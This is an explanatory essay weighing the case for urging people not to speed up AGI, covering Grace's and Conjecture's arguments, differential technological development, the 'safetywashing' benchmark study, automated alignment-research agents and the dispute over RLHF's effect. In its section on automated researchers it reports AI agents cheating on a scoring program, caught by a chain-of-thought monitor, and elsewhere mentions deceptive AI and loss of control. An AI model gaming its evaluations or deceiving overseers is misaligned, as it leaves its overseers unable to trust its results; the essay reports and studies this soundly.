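# Is It Good to Urge People Not to Speed Up AGI?

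## The advice not to accelerate AGI and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies are trying to build it, and some observers, including some of the companies' own staff, fear they will succeed before anyone knows how to make such a system safe. They worry most about losing control of a system more capable than its makers, which would act on goals nobody meant to give it and which nobody could stop. Researchers try to prevent this through alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions.

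Nobody knows how likely such a disaster is. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) reports that surveyed machine-learning researchers gave a median 5 to 10% chance that AI destroys humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the field's founding figures, has said 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These are opinions, not measurements, but anyone who accepts numbers like them has an obvious reason not to speed up AGI and to ask others not to. It is much less obvious whether asking does more good than harm.

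Researchers commonly divide work on AI into capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. The same companies do both. Scott Alexander, in an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), compared this to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams at the time worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest capabilities companies. This arrangement can be reasonable, since people who build aeroplanes also work on preventing crashes. A single project can also count as both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes a chatbot both better behaved and a better product.

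### Where the advice came from

The worry about speeding up AI is older than the current boom. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Beckstead described it as an idea "we sometimes hear" and disagreed, arguing that advanced AI could help against other global catastrophes, so its earlier arrival might shorten the world's exposure to them. Grace, writing in December 2022, quotes him in a footnote but had not heard that reply lately. By her account, "don't actively speed up AI progress" was already a popular position among people worried about extinction.

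Grace complained that they stopped there and would not even consider slowing AI down. She used the term broadly, to include lower overall speed, a shift of effort from riskier projects to safer ones, or a halt to some kinds of work until people had strong grounds to trust them. She spent much of the essay arguing that restraint is ordinary. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have refrained from human cloning without an explicit agreement between them. Grace also doubted that restraint needs a treaty. People don't need a negotiated ban to keep them from eating sand, and if a dangerous AI would be bad for its own builder, spreading good information may likewise be enough.

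Grace's examples show that societies hold back valuable technologies. They are weaker evidence about advice to individuals, because in most of them a regulator, a law or a strong taboo held the technology back. The closest match on her list is the moratorium that early researchers on recombinant DNA organised among themselves. She tentatively leaned towards slowing AI, but said she could go either way on any near-term attempt and mainly wanted people to think about it.

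Two months later Conjecture, an AI safety company, addressed a narrower audience in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023): alignment researchers, some of whom were doing work that also made models more capable. Conjecture argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard speeding up public progress towards it as plainly bad. It responded to two excuses: that somebody else would soon do the same work anyway, and that it is safer to draw out a model's hidden abilities now than to be surprised by them later. Conjecture answered that small early gains compound, and it demanded a much higher standard of proof from anyone who wants to advance capabilities for safety's sake.

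By the autumn of 2026, some heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, had publicly supported slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that his company, Anthropic, and its rivals must do so. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed in public, though neither had endorsed his whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that on 30 November Amodei proposed giving the US government the power to halt development temporarily.

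### What advocates ask for

Individuals hear some or all of these requests:

- Don't do certain research. Conjecture asked alignment researchers not to squeeze every possible ability out of existing models.
- Don't publish certain results. Grace's precedent comes from nuclear physics in the 1940s, when Leo Szilárd and others wanted to avoid helping Germany. Some authors sent papers to journals to establish who had found what, and asked the journals to hold back publication indefinitely.
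- Don't take certain jobs. Alexander imagined people glaring a little at a friend who goes into capabilities research, where they would once have admired the new project.
- Don't buy certain products. A person who follows this cancels a paid chatbot subscription, on the ground that the fee helps to pay for the next model.
- Don't invest in certain firms. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026); somebody who accepts the advice would have left those shares alone.

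Advocates want companies to slow down or pause. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its latest model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, though advocacy may have played no part in the decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so a person can favour slower progress and reject a halt. Other people want governments to impose a halt. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called on Congress that same November to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds. Cancelling a subscription is a much smaller step than passing an act of Congress, so an argument that supports one may not support the other.

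### Three questions that people run together

Someone who tells a friend "don't work on that" is usually claiming that the work brings AGI sooner, that getting AGI sooner is worse, and that the advice will help.

An action accelerates AGI if it makes AI reach a given level of capability sooner than it otherwise would have. On the simplest view, a discovery that a rival would have made a month later brings AGI forward by at most a month, however important the discovery is. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defended RLHF partly by arguing that others would have developed it without help from safety researchers.

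Whether acceleration is bad is a separate question from how much RLHF sped up progress. Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would leave an overhang, unused potential that allows a sudden jump in capability once somebody exploits it. Progress would be slower now and more abrupt later. This argument is about the value of speed, so it would hold even if RLHF had sped up progress a lot. A commenter on the forum copy of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* complained that Conjecture had blurred the distinction. The commenter pointed out that "Others would do it anyway" implies only that the damage is small and doesn't give anyone a reason to advance capabilities.

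Whether to urge others to abstain also depends on how people react. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected that a push to slow AGI research through regulation would fail and would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. He could be right even if slower progress would be much safer. Conversely, a boycott too small to delay anything might still do some good if it caught a legislator's attention.

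The advocacy is net positive if the world with it is better than the world without it, once everyone has adjusted. Suppose it persuades ten engineers to turn down jobs at a frontier developer, and the company hires ten others within a month. The effect is a short delay, and perhaps slightly weaker hires or a staff that cares less about safety. The comparison also has to count what the advocates would otherwise have done with their time, which might have been safety research.

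"Reliably" also means that the verdict must hold under reasonable changes of assumption. Beckstead's point shows how a verdict can fail to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by half a percentage point but raises the chance of other disasters by a tenth of a point, because the world goes another year without advanced AI to help prevent them. Delay then reduces the overall risk. But if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by only a twentieth of a point, it increases the overall risk. If informed people can reasonably hold either figure, nobody can reliably say that delay is good, even if it is.

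Grace drew a similar contrast between actions that are robustly good and those that look good on one model of the world but are terrible if that model is wrong. She put slowing dangerous technology in the robust group. This is in slight tension with her own spreadsheet models of competition between AI developers, in which whether it was better to go faster or slower depended on many parameters, all within plausible ranges.

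### The argument in five premises

For the advice to do good in the way its advocates intend, five things have to be true:

1. People can recognise which actions accelerate AGI.
2. Abstaining from those actions delays AGI by enough to matter.
3. Delay lowers total harm.
4. Abstaining does not forfeit something worth more than the delay.
5. Advocacy produces restraint, without a larger effect in the opposite direction.

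Each of these assumptions is plausible but uncertain. Work that speeds up AGI is hard to recognize because capabilities and safety work overlap. Conjecture held that no clear line separates uncovering a model's existing abilities from discovering new ones, and took this as a reason to avoid both. Because of this overlap, a well-meaning researcher may not know which of her projects the advice covers.

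The length of any delay is just as uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace thought even a year could be worthwhile. It gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, only a tiny fraction of which must go into useful work, and public opinion or relations between governments may shift in the meantime. But she also gave reasons why moving faster might be safer. For instance, safety research may go better with more advanced systems to study. If so, a developer with a limited lead should wait until later to slow down. She knew of no decisive analysis of these points and thought they could all go either way.

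People who stay out of capabilities work give up some skill, since that work can prepare a person for safety work, and some influence over what a company does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled wondering early on whether to work in AI at all, and concluded that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, a careful person who stays out loses a chance to reduce the risk, though it is relevant that Amodei runs a company that needs such people. Grace was sceptical. She argued that, on the usual account of AI risk, the sentiments of whoever switches the machine on matter very little, although she would still very much want to be in the room.

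Byrnes's fear of a backlash and an objection that Grace credits to Alexander both concern the premise about advocacy. The objection is that criticism will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones will build AGI first. Grace replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either and that many already share the worry, so a call for caution need not antagonize them. Some of her confidence that people are easy to persuade came from conversations with a makeup artist, a driver in Santiago and her therapist, which are weak evidence of how engineers respond when asked to give up a job.

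Suppose a reader gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, meaning that the truth of one tells her nothing about the others. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. She would need about 87% confidence in each premise for all five to be as likely as not, and about 98% to be 90% sure of all five.

The premises are surely not independent. If people can't tell which actions accelerate AGI, their abstaining will hardly delay it, so those two premises tend to be true or false together. This raises the probability that all five premises are true, though it can't exceed 80% if each is 80% likely. Other dependencies probably lower it. The researcher whose absence would delay AGI the most may well be the one with the most valuable influence inside a company, so evidence that abstaining would cause a long delay is also some evidence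 that it would give up valuable influence. The 33% figure is an illustration of how quickly confidence falls over a long argument, not an estimate.

A joint probability of 33% leaves the conclusion unproven, but the remaining 67% is not the chance of harm. If abstaining delays nothing, the main losses are the effort spent on advocacy and whatever the abstainers gave up. Serious harm requires something more specific, such as a delay that makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives, or a backlash that outweighs the restraint. The premises can also be partly true. Grace complained that people thinking about AI risk tend to treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all, when a modest delay has modest value.

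The sizes of the possible gains and losses matter as much as their probabilities. If the advocacy has a 33% chance of doing 10 units of good, a 50% chance of doing nothing and a 17% chance of doing 10 units of harm, it does 1.6 units of good on average. If the possible harm is 30 units instead, the average is a loss of 1.8 units, even though the probability that all five premises hold is the same.

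## Which actions count as accelerating AI progress

Anyone who wants to follow the advice has to know which of her actions would speed up AGI. People who argue about this use at least three tests, often without saying which one they mean:

- Intention: she is trying to make AI more capable.
- Contribution: her work ends up in a more capable system, whatever she meant by it.
- Counterfactual effect: AGI arrives earlier than it would have without her work, after everyone else has adjusted.

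Only the counterfactual test measures what advocates fear. Let T₁(c) be the date at which AI reaches capability level c if a researcher acts, and T₀(c) the date if she doesn't. Her action accelerates AI at that level by T₀(c) − T₁(c). This amount can vary with the level. Suppose she discovers a trick that lets chatbots reach some maths score four months early. If a shortage of chips is holding up AGI and her trick doesn't relieve it, AGI may arrive no sooner. Nobody observes both dates, so anyone who applies this test has to guess at least one of them.

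That is probably why people fall back on easier tests, such as intention, which a person can check before she starts. Some researchers argue that someone who isn't aiming to improve capabilities needn't worry about doing so as a by-product. Many skilled people are trying hard to improve models' performance and find it difficult, so she is unlikely to do it by accident. The scientists who first studied nuclear fission are a counterexample, since they weren't trying to build a weapon. It is also unclear whose intention counts. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, may only want to understand them, but they work for a company that sells models and can use what they learn.

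Contribution is easier to establish afterwards, from acknowledgements and reference lists, but it includes work that made no difference to when AGI arrives. If three teams independently find the same method in the same month, all three have contributed, but the field would have lost almost nothing without any one of them.

### When a safety finding becomes a better architecture

The tests give different answers in a case from interpretability research. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely as the next word. The team wanted to understand how such models work, and many people hope this understanding will help in checking models for dangerous tendencies.

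That December another group published H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a new architecture, or basic layout for a neural network. The usual architecture, the transformer, relies on attention, a step that compares every word in a text with every other. If a text is ten times longer, attention takes about a hundred times as much computation. H3's computation grows with n log n for a text of n words, so going from 1,000 words to 10,000 takes about 13 times as much. Its designers wrote that the induction-heads paper had inspired their sketch of how a model solves one kind of memory task.

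Anthropic's team accelerated AI progress if we judge by contribution, since its finding helped others design a way to handle long texts with less computation, but not if we judge by intention. Its counterfactual effect was probably very small. H3's designers might well have understood their memory task without Anthropic's paper, and several alignment researchers who discussed the case in 2023 doubted that it would shorten the wait for AGI. Engineers have built many special structures into neural networks and then dropped most of them, because bigger networks with plainer designs did as well or better. Still, a judgement from 2023 can't be final, since an architecture's main use may emerge years later.

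Interpretability may have helped AI progress more in less visible ways. According to the essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, long study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". That study included work on attention sinks, which are words that attract a lot of attention but matter little to the meaning. The essay defends interpretability against the charge that it isn't useful and calls for more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. Someone who fears acceleration could cite the same improvements as a reason to keep results private.

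Some interpretability researchers reply that their current tools are too crude to help anybody build a better model. If so, the tools are probably also too crude to help much with safety. If a tool showed how a Go-playing network chooses its moves so clearly that a programmer could replace the network with handwritten code, it would greatly help people both check the system for hidden aims and build a stronger one. On this view, findings about neural networks become useful for alignment and for capabilities at about the same rate. Others think researchers can separate the two by choosing carefully what to study. For example, studying only how a model represents its goals may help people control it and do little else. Past papers can't settle the disagreement because it is mostly about results that nobody has yet.

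### The order in which technologies arrive

A person who knows that her project speeds up AI still may not know whether to do it. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed paying attention to the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) goes through Bostrom's original passage almost line by line.

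Bostrom doubted that anyone could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology. With something like destructive nanobots, tiny machines that copy themselves, a single breach might be fatal. But he thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, for instance by putting defences in place before many countries could build the nanobots. Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily, because an imperfect ban can still help, just as the locks on Nielsen's house leave him better off even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

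An action can speed up AI and still improve the order in which dangers and defences arrive. Suppose, using invented dates, that AI able to help design a deadly virus would arrive in 2032, and a good defence against such viruses in 2033. A project that makes AI better at biology brings the dangerous ability forward to 2031 and the defence to 2030. The project accelerates AI by at least a year, but the defence now arrives a year before the danger instead of a year after it. If the defence had moved only to 2032, it would still arrive a year after the danger, and the project would not have improved the order.

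Bostrom's paper, which coined the term "differential technological development", contains a much bolder example, because it classed superintelligence among the technologies to promote. Much as Beckstead did later, Bostrom argued that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it would help to reduce other risks. For example, it would shorten the interval between dangerous nanobots and adequate defences. He also argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them.

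Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would accept Bostrom's classification, and wonders how much such judgements depend on what people are worried about at the time. Around 2002, people talked a lot about nanotechnology and less about AI. But he is coming to think it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies.

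Nielsen's other examples are also hard to classify. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it readier to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. Bostrom listed surveillance as a way to reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen has heard brain-computer interfaces called obviously defensive by some people and obviously offensive by others. He wants independent evaluators to reconsider regularly whether a given line of work qualifies. Bostrom's test is a better guide than speed alone, but it is harder to use because it requires a forecast for at least two technologies.

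The forum post *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues for a looser version of the idea, in which people accelerate whatever makes society adapt to AI's dangers. Its main example is Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, which it says posed little danger itself but made artists and the public take AI's abilities and fake images more seriously. The post gives no measurements to support this. One commenter replied that such a strategy works only if people know roughly where AI becomes uncontrollable and can all stop before they get there.

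### Publishing methods

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which often improves the answer. Conjecture used it as an example of the value of obscurity, concluding that the delay before it became widely known had "drastically" slowed progress. By its account, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a language model, knew the trick for a few years before it spread. Developers then began training models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable.

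Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, asked in the comments why anybody should believe this. Conjecture's sequence of events doesn't establish it. The method certainly contributed to more capable systems, but estimating the delay requires knowing what developers would have done with it in earlier years, when models were weaker and perhaps gained less from it, and how soon they would have found it themselves. The AI Dungeon story suggests that professional researchers would have found the method before long, since people playing a game stumbled on it. But if Conjecture's history is right, researchers missed it for a few years, so keeping such a discovery quiet might delay progress meaningfully.

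Scaling laws raise a similar problem. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model improves with more computation, data or size. Publishing one gives developers grounds to expect that a larger training run will be worthwhile, and can help them plan it, though it doesn't improve any existing model. Publication also helps regulators and safety researchers anticipate the next generation of models.

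If developers use the formula to plan a more capable model, publishing it contributed to that progress. How much it sped them up depends on how easily they could have worked out the formula themselves. Developers with enough computers to exploit a scaling law are also the best placed to run the experiments behind it, so smaller or later entrants may gain more from publication than the leaders do. In that case, publication would mainly add competitors and do little to change when the leader reaches AGI.

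### Benchmarks that reward capability

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which models are scored. Building one gives developers something to compete on, though it doesn't itself make any model more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks encourage developers to improve safety or merely to build more capable models.

They first measured general ability, using the scores of 26 chat models of the time on a dozen ordinary tests, including maths problems, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the direction along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. The capabilities score of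 model i is (B·PC₁)ᵢ, a weighted sum of its rescaled test results.

For each safety benchmark, they then computed the Spearman correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their safety scores, with higher safety scores always meaning safer. This correlation compares rankings, so it is 100% when both scores put the models in the same order and −100% when the orders are opposite. The capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

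| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY), used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| Everyday moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment of groups in simulated decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
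| Not repeating the user's own opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous biological knowledge (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability. A company can raise its score on one of these by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress in safety, a practice they called safetywashing. They also found verbal arguments a poor guide to which benchmarks were affected. Researchers had given similar reasons for thinking that resistance to jailbreaks and performance on ANLI, an older collection of examples that people wrote to fool language models, were distinct from general ability. But ANLI scores correlated with capabilities at 81.5%, while resistance to jailbreaks had a negative correlation.

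The study bears on acceleration only indirectly. A high correlation shows that more capable models score better on a benchmark, not that work on the benchmark makes models more capable. A low correlation doesn't show that a project avoids acceleration either, since a method that makes a chatbot less sycophantic may also make it easier to sell. The results are stronger evidence against judging work by who does it. Ren and colleagues complained that people tend to accept research from a safety team as safety research by default, which is a lazy form of the intention test. They went further and called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because they left out areas without established benchmarks, including work on making models' inner workings transparent.

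These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues wanted developers to recheck them as training methods changed. Some later benchmarks aim to measure honesty more directly. MASK, which Ren and others published in 2025, tests for deception, meaning that a model under pressure states something it otherwise treats as false. More factual knowledge alone isn't enough for a model to do well on that test.

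### AI agents that do alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. A team of five agents, all running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and its teammates' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

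The program converts each benchmark score into the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline), and combines these shares by their geometric mean. A method that doesn't beat the baseline on every benchmark therefore gets zero overall. The program also rejects methods that make the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school maths or following instructions.

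For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

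Much of this machinery isn't specific to safety. The code is public, and anyone who replaced the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks would have the beginnings of an automated capabilities researcher. The swap might even make the agents' work easier. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability once the remaining faults appear only in long, expensive runs, because feedback on capability is easier to get. The safety work itself could also produce capability gains, since their check on general ability catches methods that make a model less able but lets through any that make it more able.

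The researchers meant to make models safer, so their work doesn't count as acceleration under the intention test. It is harder to dismiss the claim that the work contributes to acceleration. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If results like this hold up, a developer could finish the alignment stage and release its next model sooner. Publishing the code may have little counterfactual effect, since developers already have strong commercial reasons to automate capabilities research and would probably have thought of it without a safety paper.

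The best argument for such work comes from Bostrom's test. Chen and colleagues say that a shortage of researchers' time is still holding up progress on these faults, and cheap agents relieve that shortage. People can also supervise agents, up to a point. A monitor that read their chains of thought helped find cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was rerunning the same model in the hope of a lucky score. Chain-of-thought prompting, whose spread worried Conjecture, now helps people oversee AI.

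But the gains apply only to faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an automated researcher's mistakes may go unnoticed where people can't reliably judge the answer. If agents speed up capabilities generally but safety only where good benchmarks exist, work on the hardest safety problems falls further behind capabilities.

### The cost of worrying about by-products

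Some people who work on AI safety complain that this worry does harm of its own. A researcher who fears advancing AI capabilities may withhold a useful result or avoid a useful project. The critics think such researchers doubt vague benefits, such as the credibility that a respected AI researcher lends to safety, but readily believe in equally vague harms, such as one paper bringing AGI closer. In the critics' view, these researchers should stop asking whether their work speeds up AI and ask only how to reduce the risk.

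Interpretability researchers have another argument for openness. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so a published result can help the smaller field a lot while adding little to the larger one. Software tools also improve when many engineers use them and report problems. Someone could reasonably accept AI being six months more advanced in five years if it meant that ordinary engineers routinely looked inside their models.

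Critics usually accept that these benefits are real but object to leaving speed out of the comparison, because less time before AGI means less time for safety research and for better laws. Some projects improve safety a lot and barely speed up AGI, while others do the reverse, and a researcher can't tell which kind hers is if she ignores speed. In some cases, caution also hinders safety work less than it seems to. If an idea is correct and any builder of AGI will need it, somebody else will eventually publish it. A safety researcher can work on it privately until then and discuss it freely afterwards.

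The reply is sound as a principle, though people who follow it report that deciding case by case is stressful and that they never learn whether they chose correctly. It is least persuasive for newcomers, because a first paper will probably have no noticeable effect on AI progress in either direction, so months of worry about publishing it are mostly wasted.

### What people can classify with confidence

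An engineer who designs a better training method for a frontier developer intends to make AI more capable, helps to do so, and very probably makes AGI arrive sooner, even if only by a day. The same is true of someone who publishes a new method that rivals can use immediately.

People can also be fairly confident that some work hardly accelerates AI, such as a newcomer's first interpretability paper, a test for one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and most research on law and policy.

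Much of what established safety researchers do is harder to classify, including general training methods such as RLHF, broad interpretability results, benchmarks that track ability, and automated alignment research. It is often easy to show that such work contributed to a more capable system, but very hard to say whether it will bring AGI sooner. A safety researcher with a good idea for training models often has no way to find out whether pursuing it would accelerate AI, whereas an engineer at a frontier developer already knows that her work does. The researcher is also more likely to take seriously the advice not to speed up AGI.

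## How much one contribution speeds up AI: the dispute over RLHF

Several people have tried to estimate, in days or weeks, how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought AGI forward. Alignment researchers developed the method for safety reasons, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. One of its inventors has since had to respond to criticism over ChatGPT's effect on the pace of AI.

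### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word on web pages, which doesn't make it good at following instructions. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps:

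1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored its answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

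The reward model scores each answer y to a prompt x as r(x, y). It estimates the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If A scores two points higher than B, the estimated chance is about 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all ranked pairs, where w is the answer the contractor preferred and l is the other.

In the third step, the language model is trained to maximise r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the probability the model now gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability it gave after the first step. The second term penalises the model for drifting from what it learned by imitation. Without it, the model may produce strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

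The first step is ordinary imitation, an idea that didn't depend on RLHF, so the dispute over speed is largely about how much the other two steps added.

### Why safety researchers built it

Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* why he had worked on RLHF. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, since people can't always tell whether a complicated action is good, and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He wanted to work on more elaborate methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge. But those methods also learn from expensive human judgements, which most researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered impractical, and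 RLHF was a way to show them that it could work.

He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. His colleague Geoffrey Irving led a larger team that finished the first language-model version in 2019, and others at OpenAI later used the method in products.

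Christiano still thinks the work was worthwhile, but he concedes that much of the follow-up research didn't work well on models as small as GPT-3. He had expected debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it turned out to need. He therefore takes seriously the objection that safety researchers could have waited until someone else built RLHF.

### A few days, or $10 billion

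Christiano gave three reasons for thinking that RLHF had done little to speed up AI. Others would have developed it anyway. It had little effect on companies' income at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution is probably small.

In a footnote he added later, he said he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten.

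Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, was baffled. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it was the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

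Christiano replied that OpenAI's underlying models had improved a lot since GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT succeeded largely because ordinary people could easily talk to it, and because few of them had noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

The InstructGPT experiments partly support each of them. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Even a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, beat the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues found that part of the gain came from a well-written prompt, and another part from then training the model by imitation. The relevant comparison for Christiano's claim is with a model that had learned only by imitation, and people preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time. That is well above the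 50% one would expect if imitation worked just as well, though it is hard to say how many subscriptions the difference would add.

OpenAI later trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and used reinforcement learning for its successor, text-davinci-003. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) found that they performed similarly on most language tasks, but that the newer model did worse on two. This fits Christiano's view that the difference was modest. However, the older model had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show what a company could have done without them. Standard tests also reveal little about how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it say something outrageous, which matters a great deal to a large company deciding whether to release it.

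Habryka thought Microsoft had supplied that missing evidence. Its Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so badly after its release in February 2023 that he called it "economically unviable", and he relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because Sydney kept repeating itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not. It is hard to conclude much without knowing how Microsoft trained it. From three imperfect comparisons, my best guess is that RLHF did more to prevent embarrassing answers than to improve the best ones. If so, Christiano probably underrated RLHF's commercial value, but Habryka's claim that it explains most of ChatGPT's success is still unproven.

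### Whether somebody else would have done it

A contribution is replaceable to the extent that others would have made it anyway. Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected RLHF to happen at some point, so his own work was "mostly a case of acceleration". He believed that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success.

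Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. He also pointed out that no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

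On the other side, Ouyang and colleagues cite much earlier work that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story-writing, some of it from 2016. Using the method to train the largest InstructGPT took only about 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A company that wanted a better chatbot had good reason to look for something like this. But it can take years for somebody to make a known idea work in a product, and Conjecture argued that this happens often in AI. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure, so Conjecture saw no reason to assume that they would quickly find every good idea.

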